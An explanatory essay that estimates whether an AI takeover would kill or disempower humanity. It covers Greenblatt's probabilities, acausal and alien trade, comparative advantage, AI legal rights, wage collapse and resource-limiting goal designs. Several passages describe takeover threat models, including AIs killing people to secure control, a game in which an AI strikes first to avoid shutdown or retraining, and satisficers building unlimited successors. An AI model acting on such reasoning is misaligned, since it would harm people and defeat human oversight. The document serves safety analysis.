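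People get a share of the AI's wealth only if its other goals have diminishing returns too. Suppose instead that each extra telescope is worth the same to the AI and takes 1 kW to run, while giving people energy *h* is worth 5 billion × ln *h* telescopes. The AI then gives people 5 billion kW, or 5 TW, and uses every further watt for telescopes. That is enough for a decent living, but people would get no more even if the AI controlled a billion galaxies. The logarithm also exaggerates the AI's concern for people, because it falls without limit as *h* approaches zero, which means the AI would give up any number of telescopes rather than leave people with nothing.

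An AI might also put a fixed value *v* on each living person. It then keeps *N* people alive only if

*N* × *v* > the value of what it gives up.

A reader of Greenblatt's notes at Redwood Research imagines an AI that loses one point for each person it kills. It gains 1,000 points for each star it uses itself and 10 for each star it gives to people. Killing everyone would lose the AI 8 billion points, as many as it would gain from using 8 million stars. The reader therefore expects the AI to slow its expansion to keep people alive, but not to give them any stars.

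Those numbers allow very little delay. If the AI could eventually reach 10²⁰ stars, it would lose 8 million of them in about four hours at the rate Ord calculates. To accept a month's delay, it would have to value each person at about a fifth of a star. That is a huge amount of energy per person, but the total for all 8 billion people is only one part in 66 billion of what the AI could reach.

Christiano's comparison with human spending makes most sense if AIs divide their resources among many goals, as people and societies do. An AI that adds up everything it values on one linear scale could sincerely care about people and still find a better use for every watt. Nobody knows which kind of preference training would produce in a very capable AI. Greenblatt measures motivation as the share of its resources an AI would give up, and calls it large if it exceeds a thousandth, so even a small motivation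 on this measure means the AI is willing to give up some of what it has.

### Greenblatt's probabilities

Greenblatt published his estimates in 2025. All of them assume that a takeover has happened. He counts humanity as extinct if the takeover causes everyone's death within 300 years, and counts people as dead if an AI alters them beyond recognition without their informed consent. He begins with deaths from industrial expansion:

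1. AIs have at least a small motivation to keep people alive with a probability of about 85%. It could come from their own preferences or from others who pay them.
2. A small motivation fails to protect people about 20% of the time. The chance that it exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, which he rounds to 70%.
3. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the motivation is large, which would overcome most of the obstacles. This cuts the failure rate to about 15% and raises the chance of success to 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%.
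4. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which helps a little more.

That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Greenblatt then adds two other causes:

| Cause | Chance that everyone dies | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large fraction die, and some smaller losses |
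| AIs that want to kill or remake people | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not kill everyone | With the 5% included, about 25% of people on average |
| All causes | About 25% | About 35% of people on average, if humanity survives |

In the 75% of cases without extinction, an average of 35% of people die, which adds about 26 percentage points to the expected death toll and brings it to about half of all people.

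A small motivation to keep humans alive can fail in three ways. One is impatience, since an AI that strongly prefers to have things sooner may not accept even a month's delay to spare them. Greenblatt notes that most forms of impatience also make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI gains less from a slow takeover and is more likely to accept a deal with humans.

A slight preference for human survival can also fail to protect people when AIs are racing each other and cannot agree to slow down. Every AI might prefer people to live, and people could still die because any AI that waited alone would fall too far behind.

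The AI might also never act on its slight preference. People and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities that have nothing to do with their other work, even when doing so takes few resources. Someone might gladly pay a cent to save a beetle but never go looking for one. Greenblatt thinks such neglect is plausible but unlikely in an AI, and that an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better able than people to handle small extra tasks.

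These estimates are judgements, because nobody has observed a takeover and the behaviour of today's systems gives little evidence about whether a weak preference would survive a vast increase in power. The reader who proposed the points for people and stars accepts the structure of Greenblatt's argument but puts the chance of even a slight motivation at no more than 10–15%. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 12% lowers the chance that a small motivation exists and is enough from about 70% to 10%, which makes extinction by far the most likely outcome.

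The reader's main reason for a lower estimate is that a takeover would be evidence that alignment had gone badly. If developers had made an AI care about people in a way that held up under extreme optimisation, it would probably not have seized power. This is a good reason, but an AI could care a thousandth as much about people as about everything else, seize power anyway, and still be willing to give up a million times more than Greenblatt thinks it needs to.

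Other participants have changed their estimates too. One commenter on Soares's post gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance in those cases that it would kill everyone. The commenter later thought both outcomes notably less likely.

### Motives for killing that are not about resources

A slight preference for human survival outweighs only slight gains, and an AI could gain much more by killing people who stood in its way. Suppose that killing most of humanity would raise an AI's chance of a successful takeover from 98% to 99%. If the AI would give up only a billionth of its resources to keep people alive, the extra 1% chance of controlling everything would be worth ten million times as much to it as their survival. Even a willingness to give up a thousandth of its resources would not be enough to stop it.

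A weaker AI would have more reason to kill because it would be less sure of winning by other means. Christiano suggests that such an AI might threaten people to make them back down, and carry out the threats. Greenblatt adds that failed takeover attempts could kill many people. If there are many rogue AIs, the chance is higher that one of them would benefit from a pandemic or another disaster. But killing can also be a disadvantage, since an AI might need human allies for a while. Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill almost nobody or most people.

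An AI that had taken over might still fear that people would build a rival. If leaving people alive created even a one-in-a-million chance that they would build an AI that displaced it, the expected loss would be a thousand times larger than a billionth of its resources. Soares expects people to try to defeat any monitoring. But if guarding against them takes as few resources as Christiano thinks, this fear is most dangerous soon after a takeover, before the AI has built its defences.

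Some AIs might want things that are incompatible with human life. Christiano suggests that they might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or simply dislike people. Greenblatt notes that humans feature so prominently in training that an AI could end up with strange preferences about them. An AI could also harm people to put pressure on someone else who cared about them. Greenblatt considers such motives unlikely, partly because an AI that thought carefully about its values would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the humans alive today. But the same reflection could weaken a specific wish to keep those humans alive.

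### Payment from aliens

An AI that did not care about people at all might still keep some alive, or store scans of their brains, to sell to any aliens it met while expanding through space who wanted humans to exist. Soares considers selling brain scans plausible, but most people would regard the destruction of their bodies as death, even if aliens later ran copies of them in a kind of zoo.

*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes sending a message into space to strengthen this incentive. The message would ask aliens to treat an AI more favourably if it had treated its creators well, and promise that humanity would do the same for AIs the aliens created. It would also become part of the AI's training data, so it might influence the AI even if no alien received it.

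The reader of Greenblatt's notes points out that such a trade requires aliens who would regret the loss of humans so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for it. But if there are many alien civilisations, only a small fraction of them would need to feel this way.

### Acausal trade

Acausal trade is cooperation between parties that cannot communicate or affect each other. Each does something the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same in return. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) describes how humans who solved alignment could use acausal trade to help humans who did not.

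The successful humans would run many simulations of societies that were about to build very capable AI. If an AI took over one of these simulated worlds, they would watch what it did. To pass, it would have to leave people free on Earth and permanently commit to not harming them, and do both before it became intelligent enough to work out whether its world was a simulation. The humans would then reward it with ten real planets. An AI that failed would get, at best, a computer to run on.

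An AI that took over the real world could not be sure that it was not in one of these simulations. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to being in one. If it spares people, it gains ten planets with probability *p* and gives up one planet, the Earth, with probability 1 − *p*. It does better on average by sparing them if

10 × *p* > 1 − *p*,

so *p* has to be more than 1/11, or about 9%. The successful humans could offer more planets if *p* was lower.

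Matolcsi recognises that the AI may lose more from delay than from giving up the planet. He estimates that a year's delay would lose it at most one part in 100 million of the resources it could reach, even if aliens were competing for them. He thinks enough people would be willing to offer one part in 10 million.

Humans might change their minds about running the simulations once they were safe. Matolcsi therefore wants to make a commitment now, but another participant compares this to a child's vow to spend all future earnings on comic books. An AI might also refuse to give up a real planet for a reward from simulators it had never seen. Or it might expect victorious AIs to run simulations that rewarded the opposite behaviour, although Matolcsi thinks humans would outbid them. The scheme would do little to prevent killing during a takeover, because a better chance of winning would be worth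 far more to the AI than the planets it would lose.

Soares doubts that the successful humans could offer enough resources. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events divide the world into branches, and humanity might succeed in some and fail in others. But if people judge the chance of success to be 20%, that does not mean humanity succeeds in 20% of the branches, because the outcome may depend on facts that are the same in nearly all of them. If success would have taken 75 lucky coin flips, only one branch in about 4 × 10²² would succeed, and the survivors could hardly secure a single star for the others even if they offered everything they had. Success may be much more common among branches that separated from ours long ago, but people there would have many more lost civilisations to help.

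Soares also thinks the simulations add nothing to the offer. An AI that cares about the wider universe would consider how much others were offering, regardless of how many copies of it they had run. He had argued that the successful humans could not direct their offers to AIs that really existed, because they could not tell which civilisations had really failed. While working out the terms of a bet with Matolcsi, he conceded that this was a mistake. He now also accepts that more than a vanishingly small share of aliens might honour such agreements. But he still considers a sale to nearby aliens a better model of what would happen, and expects people's fate to be strange rather than pleasant.

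All these trades need distant beings who care about humans and an AI that takes them seriously. There is no evidence about either. Greenblatt's 85% includes both such trades and the AI's own preferences, but he does not estimate how much each contributes.

### Survival without power

If AIs spared humanity for any of these reasons, they would probably give it little. Nesov (2025), in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, thinks humans would probably survive and live well on modest resources but never regain control of the future.

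People treat farm animals badly because they want something from them, but Nesov argues that technologically mature AIs would have no use for humans and so no reason to exploit them. Once the AIs had decided how much matter and energy to give people, they could use it to give them as good a life as physics allowed. A small part of those resources would be enough to run the systems that kept humanity safe and stopped it from becoming a threat.

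The argument depends on AIs caring at least a little about human welfare. Nesov compares this to how people would probably feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. They would not want it to die out or suffer if they could prevent this safely while giving up very little. Training on human writing might give AIs a similar attitude, but they would also have to preserve it in all their successors.

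One commenter doubts that this balance would be stable, arguing that AIs would let humans die out if they valued them slightly less and would share some power with them if they valued them slightly more. The logarithmic calculation is evidence against this, because any share between a trillionth and a thousandth of the Sun's output would keep everyone alive without giving people much influence. The objection is stronger for linear preferences, where a small change in weight can reduce people's share from everything to nothing.

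Another commenter points to how people have treated indigenous populations and endangered species, and asks why AIs that learned from humans would do better. Nesov thinks species now die out mostly when they are hard or expensive to preserve, which would not be true of humanity once AIs were powerful enough. But early on, sparing people might require an AI to give up a lot, since an impatient one could want to use the whole biosphere. Nesov accepts that an AI reluctant enough to spend resources on people might not even scan their brains. It could let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives, which would preserve what Nesov calls the future of humanity.

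Even if nobody died, people would lose almost everything they could have had. Nesov uses an estimate that about 4 billion galaxies are reachable. With only a tiny share of them, people could never develop minds as powerful as the leading AIs, and their civilisation would run out of energy sooner in the very distant future. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider this a cosmic tragedy. One of Soares's critics replies that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies.

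Nesov concludes that humanity has little reason to hurry. Humanity would lose only about one part in 5.5 million of the reachable universe by waiting a thousand years to build such AIs, according to Ord's figures, but would lose nearly all of it if AIs took over and left people a billionth of it.

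## Losing resources through trade and prices instead of seizure

People could also lose the resources they live on without an AI seizing anything. AIs could buy up land and energy, or bid up their prices until many people could no longer afford food. A common hope is that trade would instead protect people, because even a very capable AI could gain by hiring them. In the model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, an agent trades only when trading brings in more than taking, so this protection would depend on how much people have to offer and how much an AI would lose by robbing them.

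### Comparative advantage

The argument for trade uses a principle that the economist David Ricardo published in 1817. A country has a comparative advantage in a product if it gives up less of other products to make it than its trading partner does. Yudkowsky explains this with two imaginary countries:

| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
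| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. Suppose instead that Sylvania makes only hot dogs and trades 15 of them to Freedonia for 30 buns. Freedonia then makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs in 25 hours, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours. Each country still ends up with 30 hot dogs and 30 buns but works fewer hours.

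Freedonia and Sylvania both gain from trade because Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make a hot dog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. At a price of 2 buns per hot dog, Sylvania does better by selling hot dogs and Freedonia does better by buying them.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that AIs could have reason to hire people even if AIs were better at every task. They compare this to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do it because her half hour is worth $500. An AI can copy itself, so it would not be short of time, but it might be short of computer chips. If its goal was to find prime numbers, it might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use all its chips for the search.

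### When a person's work covers their keep

The hot-dog example assumes that Sylvania's workers will stay alive and keep the resources they live on. Suppose an hour of work takes the same energy in both countries, and Freedonia could take Sylvania's energy. Freedonia could then use the energy behind 45 hours of Sylvania's work to make 75 hot dogs. By trading, it gets only 15 and has to pay for them. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans could not always gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land.

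An AI guided only by gain would therefore support a person only while

value of the person's work > value of the best other use of the land, energy and matter that support the person.

Even on the best farmland, growing one person's food takes about 33 kW of sunlight. Solar panels with 20% efficiency on the same land would supply 6.6 kW, enough to run six AI chips at 1,000 watts each. To afford the land, the person would have to do work worth more to the AI than the work of those six chips, after subtracting the cost of building the chips and panels. If the person's food took half an acre of ordinary farmland, their work would have to be worth more than that of 80 chips, again after subtracting building costs.

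Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if the AI is short of something people need to live. An AI short of energy would do better to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". An AI short of computer chips could still feed people, who do not need chips. Salib and Goldstein add that a very capable AI might end its energy shortage by inventing fusion reactors, which would leave chips as the scarce resource.

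Comparative advantage might protect people for a while, but factories can make more chips, and every new chip needs power. A maximiser with a use for more computing would keep building chips until it ran short of energy, materials or ways to get rid of heat. On Earth, waste heat would set a limit even if fusion fuel were unlimited. People also need that energy and a tolerable climate, so comparative advantage is least reliable in the long run.

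### Horses after cars

Horses are the usual example of workers who came to cost more to keep than their work was worth. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million in 1960. Before tractors spread, roughly a quarter of the country's cropland grew feed for these animals, and farmers later used most of that land for other things. Horses could still pull as well as before, and may still have had a comparative advantage in some kinds of hauling, but their work was often worth less than their hay. Yudkowsky notes that some went to glue factories.

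Unlike horses, people own nearly all the world's land and machines, and in many countries they elect the governments that set taxes. Horses owned nothing, so they could not live on rent or buy shares in car companies, and they could not vote for a tax on tractors. Their owners also controlled how many foals were born, and much of the decline in horse numbers came from breeding fewer of them.

The horse analogy therefore fits a person who lives entirely on wages much better than it fits a landowner. It would fit everyone if AIs could ignore property rights and elections. The United States still has several million horses, mostly because people enjoy riding and racing them. That enjoyment is closer to the slight preference for humans that might lead AIs to spare them than it is to a wage.

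### Legal rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein think trade could keep the peace even between people and an AI with conflicting goals, as long as each could seriously hurt the other. Under present law an AI is its developer's property. A company that finds its AI has the wrong goals will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI has a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein represent this with illustrative payoffs:

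| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000, although both could have had 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for computing time, and a court could enforce the sale. A peace treaty would not be enforceable in this way, because if one side destroyed the other, no court would be left. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, while an attack brings in 5,000 once and ends all trade. After 1,667 exchanges, both sides have gained more from trade than either could have gained by attacking.

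Matthew Barnett (2024), a researcher now at the AI company Mechanize, shared an earlier version of the paper and wrote that it matched many of his thoughts about AI governance.

The number 1,667 assumes that a distant exchange is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that valuing later exchanges less would only increase the number needed, but this is true only if the traders are very patient. If each exchange is worth a fraction *r* less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/*r*, which is more than 5,000 only if *r* is below 0.06%. This limit allows an AI that trades daily to value things about 20% less for each year it has to wait, but one that trades yearly to value them only 0.06% less. The same limit applies to the chance, at each exchange, that trade ends for some other reason.

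Trade can also break down because of mistrust. Even in the version with contracts, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, so each side must trust the other to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein hope legal rights would signal peaceful intentions. They cite evidence that trade reduces conflict among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence, and in an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But a very capable AI could do without people more easily than either side in these cases could do without the other.

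### The terms a weak party can get

Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some division that both prefer to a war. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, and they can bargain over the remaining 20%.

The same calculation gives much worse terms to a weaker party. If the AI wins with probability *p* and the war destroys a fraction *d* of resources, the AI can expect *p* × (1 − *d*) from fighting and will not accept less. The most people can get is

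1 − *p* × (1 − *d*).

In the example, this is 60%. It falls to about 0.2% if the AI has a 99.9% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 0.1% of resources.

Whether people could live on a 0.2% share depends on when they got it. That share of the 20 TW the world uses today would be 5 watts per person, a twentieth of the energy in their food. The same share of the Sun's whole output would be about 96 TW per person. People would therefore need the largest share while the AI industry was young, which is also when the industry would have the most reason to press for a small one.

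People could try to get better terms by threatening to destroy resources if they lost. Salib and Goldstein mention an automatic "dead hand" system that would do this, like the one Russia is thought to have for launching nuclear weapons. The threat would have to be believable and cover enough of the AI's resources to make a difference. Once most of those resources were in space, destroying the ones on Earth might not be enough.

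A bargain also has to last, but an AI that expects to become much stronger can accept generous terms now and break them once it could easily win a war. People who foresee this have a reason to attack early. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, including bans on buying weapons or political influence and on AIs improving themselves without human supervision. They would not give AIs a right to copy themselves freely or a broad right to privacy, since war is more likely when each side misjudges the other's strength.

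Salib and Goldstein claim only that legal rights would help with AIs of moderate power. An AI that could win a war with almost no losses, and had nothing to gain from trade, would attack whether or not it had rights. The proposal is most useful if AIs stay moderately powerful for a long time, but they might pass through that stage quickly.

### Wages below subsistence

Even if every bargain held and AIs never broke a law, people could still become unable to buy what they need. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz raised this possibility in 2017 and compared it to the world of Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that growing populations would keep wages near the minimum needed to survive. In their version, the growing population consists of machines, which compete with people for scarce resources such as land and energy.

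Barnett worked out a simple version of the argument in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every job a person can. Barnett describes the economy with a standard formula:

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1.

*Y* is total output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *W* is land or any other resource that investment cannot increase. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is *aY*/*L*. AIs that can replace people count as labour, so building a billion of them is like adding a billion workers. If *c* is 0.1 and labour and capital both grow a millionfold while land stays fixed, wages fall by three-quarters unless technology improves.

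Technology might well improve enough to prevent this, and Barnett thinks wages could rise for many years after AGI arrives. But progress cannot continue at a steady rate forever. Even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AIs lowers wages.

The price of land is a more immediate problem for people who have to buy food. By the same formula, a hectare earns a rent of *cY*/*W*, so the number of hectares that one worker's wage can rent is

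(*a*/*c*) × (*W*/*L*).

The level of technology doesn't change how much land a wage can rent, because it raises wages and rents equally. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.1. The world has about 4.8 billion hectares of farmland and pasture and roughly 4 billion workers, so a year's wage rents about 7 hectares. If AIs did 35 times as much work as people do, a year's wage would rent only 0.2 hectares (half an acre), the area that Liu allows for one person's vegetarian diet, with nothing left for seed, housing or children. Better technology would help only if it produced more food from the same land, or made food without farmland.

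These numbers depend on the formula's assumption that landowners receive a fixed share of income. Wages would be higher if expansion into space made land and energy less scarce, and lower if AIs needed land more than today's industries do.

When only people work, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers die or have fewer children and the resulting labour shortage raises wages. AIs remove this floor because they can keep working for the cost of their energy and hardware. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, similarly finds that wages after AGI converge to the value of the computing resources that could do the same work. If a 1,000-watt chip could replace a worker, its electricity for an eight-hour day would cost 80 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The wage would approach that amount plus the rent on the chip, which could keep wages high while chips were scarce.

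Comparative advantage implies that there is some wage at which hiring a person is worthwhile, but that wage could be too low to buy food. Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

Forecasts for the next few years are far milder. In the most extreme scenario of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, US output is 32% higher by 2030 and wages in office and other cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI. Other wages grow faster than they otherwise would. AIs in that scenario cannot yet replace people at everything, so workers remain valuable where AIs still depend on human work.

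### Who owns the land and the machines

A wage below subsistence is fatal only to someone with no other income. Barnett says he does not expect people to starve, because they could live on dividends, welfare or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people also earn income from investments.

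The formula supports this if people own enough land. When *c* is 0.1, landowners receive a tenth of all output, no matter how many AIs there are. If everyone owned an equal share of the world's farmland and pasture, each person would have 0.6 hectares, three times the half acre. They could farm it or live on the rent, which would rise as the AI economy grew.

However, the poorer half of humanity owns only about 2% of the world's wealth, so many of these people would depend on transfers. Those transfers would take a smaller share of resources as industry grew. The 5 TW needed to give everyone a decent living is a quarter of present energy use, but only 0.4% of the 1,200 TW at which waste heat becomes a serious problem.

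Both solutions protect people only while courts, police and armies uphold the deeds and tax laws, and AIs might eventually do most of that work. People could also sell their land and shares, spend the money and have nothing to live on later. A sale might be reasonable for the seller and still raise food prices for people who own nothing.

Such an outcome could be legal at every step and still be unacceptable to people on reflection. An AI with a human-aligned utility function would stop bidding for farmland, or pay for people's food, before anyone went hungry. A human-regarding AI might do so only if it valued people's lives more than what it could do with the land.

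### What data centres take today

So far the competition is small by these standards. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026). That averages 55 gigawatts, or about 7% of the 800 gigawatts in the food people eat. It was also about 1.7% of the world's electricity, which totalled 28,600 terawatt-hours according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026). AI's share is smaller, because data centres also do much other work.

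Data centres' electricity demand rose by 17% in 2025, compared with 3% for electricity demand as a whole, and demand from data centres built for AI rose by 50%. In its report on AI and energy, the IEA expected data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. By November its projection was about 1,000 (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026), which is 114 gigawatts on average. If use kept doubling every five years, it would equal the energy in people's food in the mid-2040s and the decent-living minimum in the late 2050s.

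Companies will probably build much less data centre capacity than they have planned. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Fifty gigawatts is nearly as much as all the world's data centres used on average in 2025. The IEA expects some projects to fail and reports shortages of grid connections, gas turbines and memory chips.

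The companies behind these projects can pay a lot for what they need. Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and their spending now exceeds the world's investment in oil and gas production. For now, though, AIs own nothing, and the bidders are companies that people own and governments can tax.

The effect of data centres on household electricity bills depends on the local grid. The IEA finds that new data centres can raise prices where power is scarce, because they require new power stations and lines. Where there is spare capacity, they can lower prices by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more electricity. In 2025 the independent monitor of PJM, a grid that serves about 67 million people in the eastern United States, attributed $9.3 billion of one year's capacity payments to existing and expected data centres. These payments, which customers ultimately fund,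 pay power stations to be available.

It is hard to tell how data centres affect household bills in 2026 because the war in the Middle East has also made gas more expensive. Regulators can protect households by charging data centres for the grid upgrades they need, or by connecting data centres sooner if they agree to use less power at busy times.

Data centres' water use is also small worldwide but can matter locally. In 2025 the IEA estimated that they consume about 560 billion litres a year, including water that power stations use to generate their electricity. That is about 5% of what 8 billion people drink and use in food, but only 0.04% of the water that a decent living for everyone requires. In a dry region, though, a single data centre can compete with households and farms for water from a river or aquifer.

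## AIs that want only a limited amount

The companies that bid for land and power can always use more of both, and so can a maximiser that wants as many telescopes as possible. An AI that could fully meet its goal might stop taking resources once it had done so. In the Bit Universe, even an indifferent AI has no reason to burn a human bit once every bit elsewhere is a 1. Researchers have proposed several rules that might make an AI stop, which are easiest to compare on one small example.

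Suppose someone tells an AI to build 1,000 telescopes, and it can choose among three plans:

| Plan | Power used | Telescopes | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factory | 10 MW | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| Two factories | 20 MW | 2,000 | 99.99% |
| All the world's industry | 20 TW | 1 billion | 99.9999% |

The last plan takes all the energy that humanity now uses. An AI that wants as many telescopes as possible picks it.

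### Bounded utility

A utility function is bounded if no outcome can score above some fixed number. The AI could get 1 point for building at least 1,000 telescopes and 0 points otherwise, so a billion telescopes would score no higher than a thousand. But like Minsky's machine, the AI would maximise its chance of success, so it would still pick the last plan.

A bound limits the value of success, but not how many resources a maximiser will use to make success more likely. Suppose each tenfold increase in power cuts the chance of failure to a tenth. An AI that used all the sunlight the Earth intercepts would fail with a probability of about 6 in 100 trillion, and would still gain by using more power. It could build spare telescopes, guard them and recount them. The agent that guards its camera forever also has a bounded goal, since its reward can never exceed 1.

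Some bounded goals can never be fully satisfied, even without uncertainty. If *n* telescopes are worth *n*/(*n* + 1,000) points, 9,000 telescopes are worth 0.9 and 999,000 are worth 0.999, but no number of telescopes is worth 1.

One large advantage of a bound is that the AI soon has little left to gain. Taking over the world's industry instead of running one factory would gain it less than 0.001 points. If the attempt carried even a 1% risk that people would switch the AI off before it built anything, one factory would be the better plan. An AI that wanted as many telescopes as possible would make the attempt even with a 99.9% risk of failure, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion telescopes is worth a million on average. A slight preference for human survival would also stop the bounded AI if it was worth more than a thousandth of the whole goal. So a bounded goal protects people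 best while a takeover is risky, and much less once the AI is almost sure to win.

An AI that has all it wants can still be dangerous. If it is indifferent to people, it has no reason to protect them from its waste heat. The number of AIs also matters, because 20,000 of them would together use as much energy as humanity does today even if each wanted only one gigawatt.

### Satisficing

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A satisficing AI accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 0.99 and one factory gives the AI a 99.9% chance of achieving its goal, it has no need to use more resources to raise that chance to 99.99%.

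However, the other two plans also pass. The rule does not rank the modest plan above them, so the outcome depends on how the AI searches. If it looks at simple plans first and stops at the first acceptable one, it builds a single factory. If it picks a plan at random from the table, it takes over the world's industry one time in three.

### Set points

A set-point goal penalises having too much as well as too little. The human body regulates its temperature this way, which biologists call homeostasis. If the AI loses 0.001 points for every telescope above or below 1,000, it loses one point with the two factories and about a million points with a billion telescopes.

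Giving each of the body's needs a set point, or target amount, makes sense because more of one cannot make up for a lack of another. An AI with these set points would gain nothing by exceeding any of them. But an AI that wanted exactly 1,000 telescopes might still take over the world's industry to build them and use everything else to make sure that the number never changed.

Set points may also limit what an AI can do. According to *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), the researcher Harry Klopf argued in 1982 that theories based on keeping close to a set point were too limited to explain intelligence, and that open-ended maximising could explain it. If Klopf was right, developers who wanted the most capable systems would tend to avoid set points.

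### Impact penalties

Developers could add an impact penalty to any task, not only to an instruction to leave people alone:

score = utility of the task − λ × impact.

The number λ sets how heavily impact counts. The AI measures impact against a baseline, such as what would have happened if it had done nothing.

Suppose impact is the power the AI uses, and the penalty λ is 0.001 points per megawatt. One factory then scores 0.989, two factories score 0.980, and taking over the world's industry scores about −20,000. Even a penalty of one ten-billionth of a point per megawatt would prevent the takeover. It would subtract 0.002 points, which is twice what the AI could gain. Such a small penalty is enough because the task's value is bounded. If the AI got 0.001 points for every telescope, without limit, the penalty would have to be roughly a billion times larger.

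Power is a poor measure of harm, though, because poisoning a river takes very little power. In 2020 Alexander Turner and colleagues suggested measuring how much an action changes the AI's ability to achieve a list of other goals. If buying a power station raised the scores the AI could reach on three such goals by 4, 2 and 0, the impact would be the average increase, 2. This directly penalises gaining resources, whatever the AI means to do with them.

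The choice of baseline can give the AI bad incentives. If the AI cures a patient who would otherwise have died, everything the patient does afterwards counts as impact, so the AI might score best by curing the disease and then letting the patient die of something else. A heavy penalty can also prevent useful changes, and so can the rule that the AI must hold omitted attributes fixed.

### Quantilisers

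In 2016 the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, an AI that picks a good plan at random instead of the best one. It starts from a baseline set of plans, such as those human engineers would suggest, ranks them by expected utility, and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

Suppose one in a million of the engineers' plans would lead to a takeover of the world's industry. A maximiser picks such a plan if it scores highest. A quantiliser with *q* = 1% picks one with a probability of at most

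0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001.

Even if all such plans are in the top 1%, they make up only one in 10,000 of the plans there. A smaller *q* gives better telescopes but weaker protection. The risk also grows with use, and could reach 63% after 10,000 independent decisions. And the AI can be no safer than the baseline plans it copies.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising a proxy unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. An agent penalised for moving away from a baseline can do better than the baseline with a much simpler proxy, provided the penalty is strong enough to prevent the catastrophe but weak enough to allow improvement.

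### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky expects limits like these to fail in a superintelligence and gives his reasons in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*.

A satisficer, an AI that wants only a limited amount, may build a maximiser, which wants as much as possible. It could write a successor without its limit or remove the limit from itself, and this might be the easiest way to reach its goal. If the goal is 1,000 telescopes, a successor that takes over the world's industry would still build them, so the plan meets the satisficer's threshold.

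Satisficing therefore does not rule out the dangerous plan of building a maximiser, but a satisficer would not necessarily choose it. Writing a maximiser is harder than running a factory, and an AI that stops at the first acceptable plan might never consider writing one. An impact penalty would rule out the plan if the penalty counted everything the maximiser did. Without such a penalty, an AI that makes many decisions and can easily build other AIs may eventually build a maximiser, because nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

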